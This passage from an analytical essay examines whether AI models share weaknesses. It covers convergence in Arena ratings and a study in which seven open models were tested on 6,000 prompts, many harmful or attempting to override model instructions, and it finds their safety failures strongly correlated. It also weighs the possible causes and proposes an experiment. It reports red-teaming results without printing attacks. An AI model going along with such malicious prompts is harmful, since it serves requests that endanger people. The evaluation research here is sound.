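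However, a common evaluation can override such differences. In another of their examples, two developers with very different production functions choose different investments but reach almost the same mix of capabilities. The second capability counts for 65% of the payoff, so both developers concentrate on it, each in its own way. The theory therefore allows developers to end up with similar or different mixes, depending on what they are good at and what the evaluation rewards.

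Raman and colleagues then examined ratings of 422 models on Arena from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

The catch-up effect also appeared within individual categories. When a developer replaced its best model, the new model improved in a category by an average of 4.8 more points for every 10 points the old one had trailed its best rival there (a coefficient of 0.48, estimated from 106 model releases). Some catching up would appear even without real improvement, because a model rated too low by chance will seem to lag and its successor will seem to gain. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and a separate check on individual votes suggested that rating noise alone would produce a coefficient of only about 0.1.

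Despite this, developers did not converge on one profile of strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average rating, then compared what remained. On average, two developers' profiles were no more alike than when the researchers shuffled the results among developers. Some differences lasted for the whole period. For example, Cohere's models were consistently better at creative writing than expected from their overall rating. Some developers also clustered together, such as Google and Meta, which were both relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. The differences between profiles first grew and then shrank, so later convergence remains possible.

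This is good evidence that competition need not make models interchangeable, but it is weak evidence about shared errors, because developers with quite different Arena profiles could still have a serious fault in common. Subtracting each category's average removes any weakness that all developers share. Arena's ratings are also relative, so if every model gave equally bad advice about medicines, none would lose votes to another because of it.

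### Do models fail on the same dangerous prompts?

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The prompts' sources labelled 53% of them as malicious because they either asked for something harmful or tried to override the model's instructions. A separate language model judged whether each reply went along with a malicious intent.

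At least one model failed on 509 of the prompts, and all seven failed on 18 of those, or 3.5%. Mishra and colleagues cite this small share to emphasize how much the failures depend on the model. But we can use the individual failure rates, which range from 1.5% to 6.2%, to calculate how often all seven would fail on the same prompt if they failed independently.

| | Observed | Expected if failures were independent |
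|---|---|---|
| At least one model fails | 509 prompts | About 1,370 |
| Exactly one model fails | 159 prompts | About 1,230 |
| All seven models fail | 18 prompts | Far below 1 |

The failures were therefore much more concentrated than chance would produce. Harmless prompts explain only a little of this. Even if every failure had occurred on a prompt labeled malicious, independent failures would have affected about 1,250 different prompts, and the expected number of prompts on which all seven models failed would still be far below one.

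The totals also allow a rough estimate of ρ. There were 1,535 failures, or about three for each of the 509 prompts, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between two models. With that much correlation, the seven models are equivalent to between 1.5 and 1.8 independent ones.

This estimate probably overstates how much different companies' safety failures overlap. Five of the 21 pairs consist of models from the same family, and on 43 prompts all three Gemma models failed while the other four did not. *Code Red!* (2025), which tested models on harmful programming requests, also found signs that models from the same family or organisation share strengths and weaknesses. A single judge assessed all the replies in Mishra and colleagues' study, so if it misread a prompt, it could wrongly mark several models as failing. It agreed with one human annotator on 95% of a sample and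 with another on 93%. The prompts also came from very different sources, some of which may be harder than others. The largest of the seven models has 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

### Can anyone isolate the benchmark's effect?

At least five causes could make failures line up, and more than one may be at work in any pair of models.

| Possible cause | How it makes failures line up | Evidence that would point to it |
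|---|---|---|
| Shared test | Developers repair the same faults and overlook the same others | Overlap grows after developers adopt the test, mainly in what it omits |
| Shared training data | Models learn the same errors from the same texts | Models already overlap before anyone tunes them for the test |
| Similar architecture | Similar designs find the same tasks difficult | Overlap shrinks when only the design changes |
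| Faulty items or judges | Good replies count as failures for every model | Overlap disappears after careful regrading |
| Copied methods | A model takes over another's weaknesses along with its training recipe or outputs | Overlap follows who copied from whom |

There is some evidence for several of these explanations. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd had overestimated and underestimated much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits the idea that models learn human errors from human texts, though it rests on only five topics. Kim and colleagues' regression links similar architecture to similar errors, but Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, a different architecture, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

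Copying or common origins are harder to see from outside. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether systems built from the same components produce the same outcomes for the same people. Kim and colleagues found a possible case on HELM, where a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no public statement of a direct relationship between the two.

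None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared benchmark. They compare finished models that differ in data, design and training. None compares developers who tuned to the same test with otherwise similar developers who did not. Raman and colleagues say their results don't establish that evaluation caused the patterns they found. The 0.13 in the example with 100 kinds of failure shows that a shared test can create correlation, but the correlations in real data could have arisen without one.

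An experiment could settle this for open models. Researchers would take several models from different developers before safety tuning and make two copies of each. They would tune one copy of each model on a shared list of 60 kinds of failure, and the other on a random 60 chosen separately for that model, with the same amount of training. Because both sets of copies would have the same designs and original data, a larger overlap in failures in the first set would have to come from the shared test. Human graders would need to check the replies so that an automated judge's errors didn't count as shared failures. Testing the untuned models as well would show whether tuning had made failures outside the test more common or merely left them unchanged.
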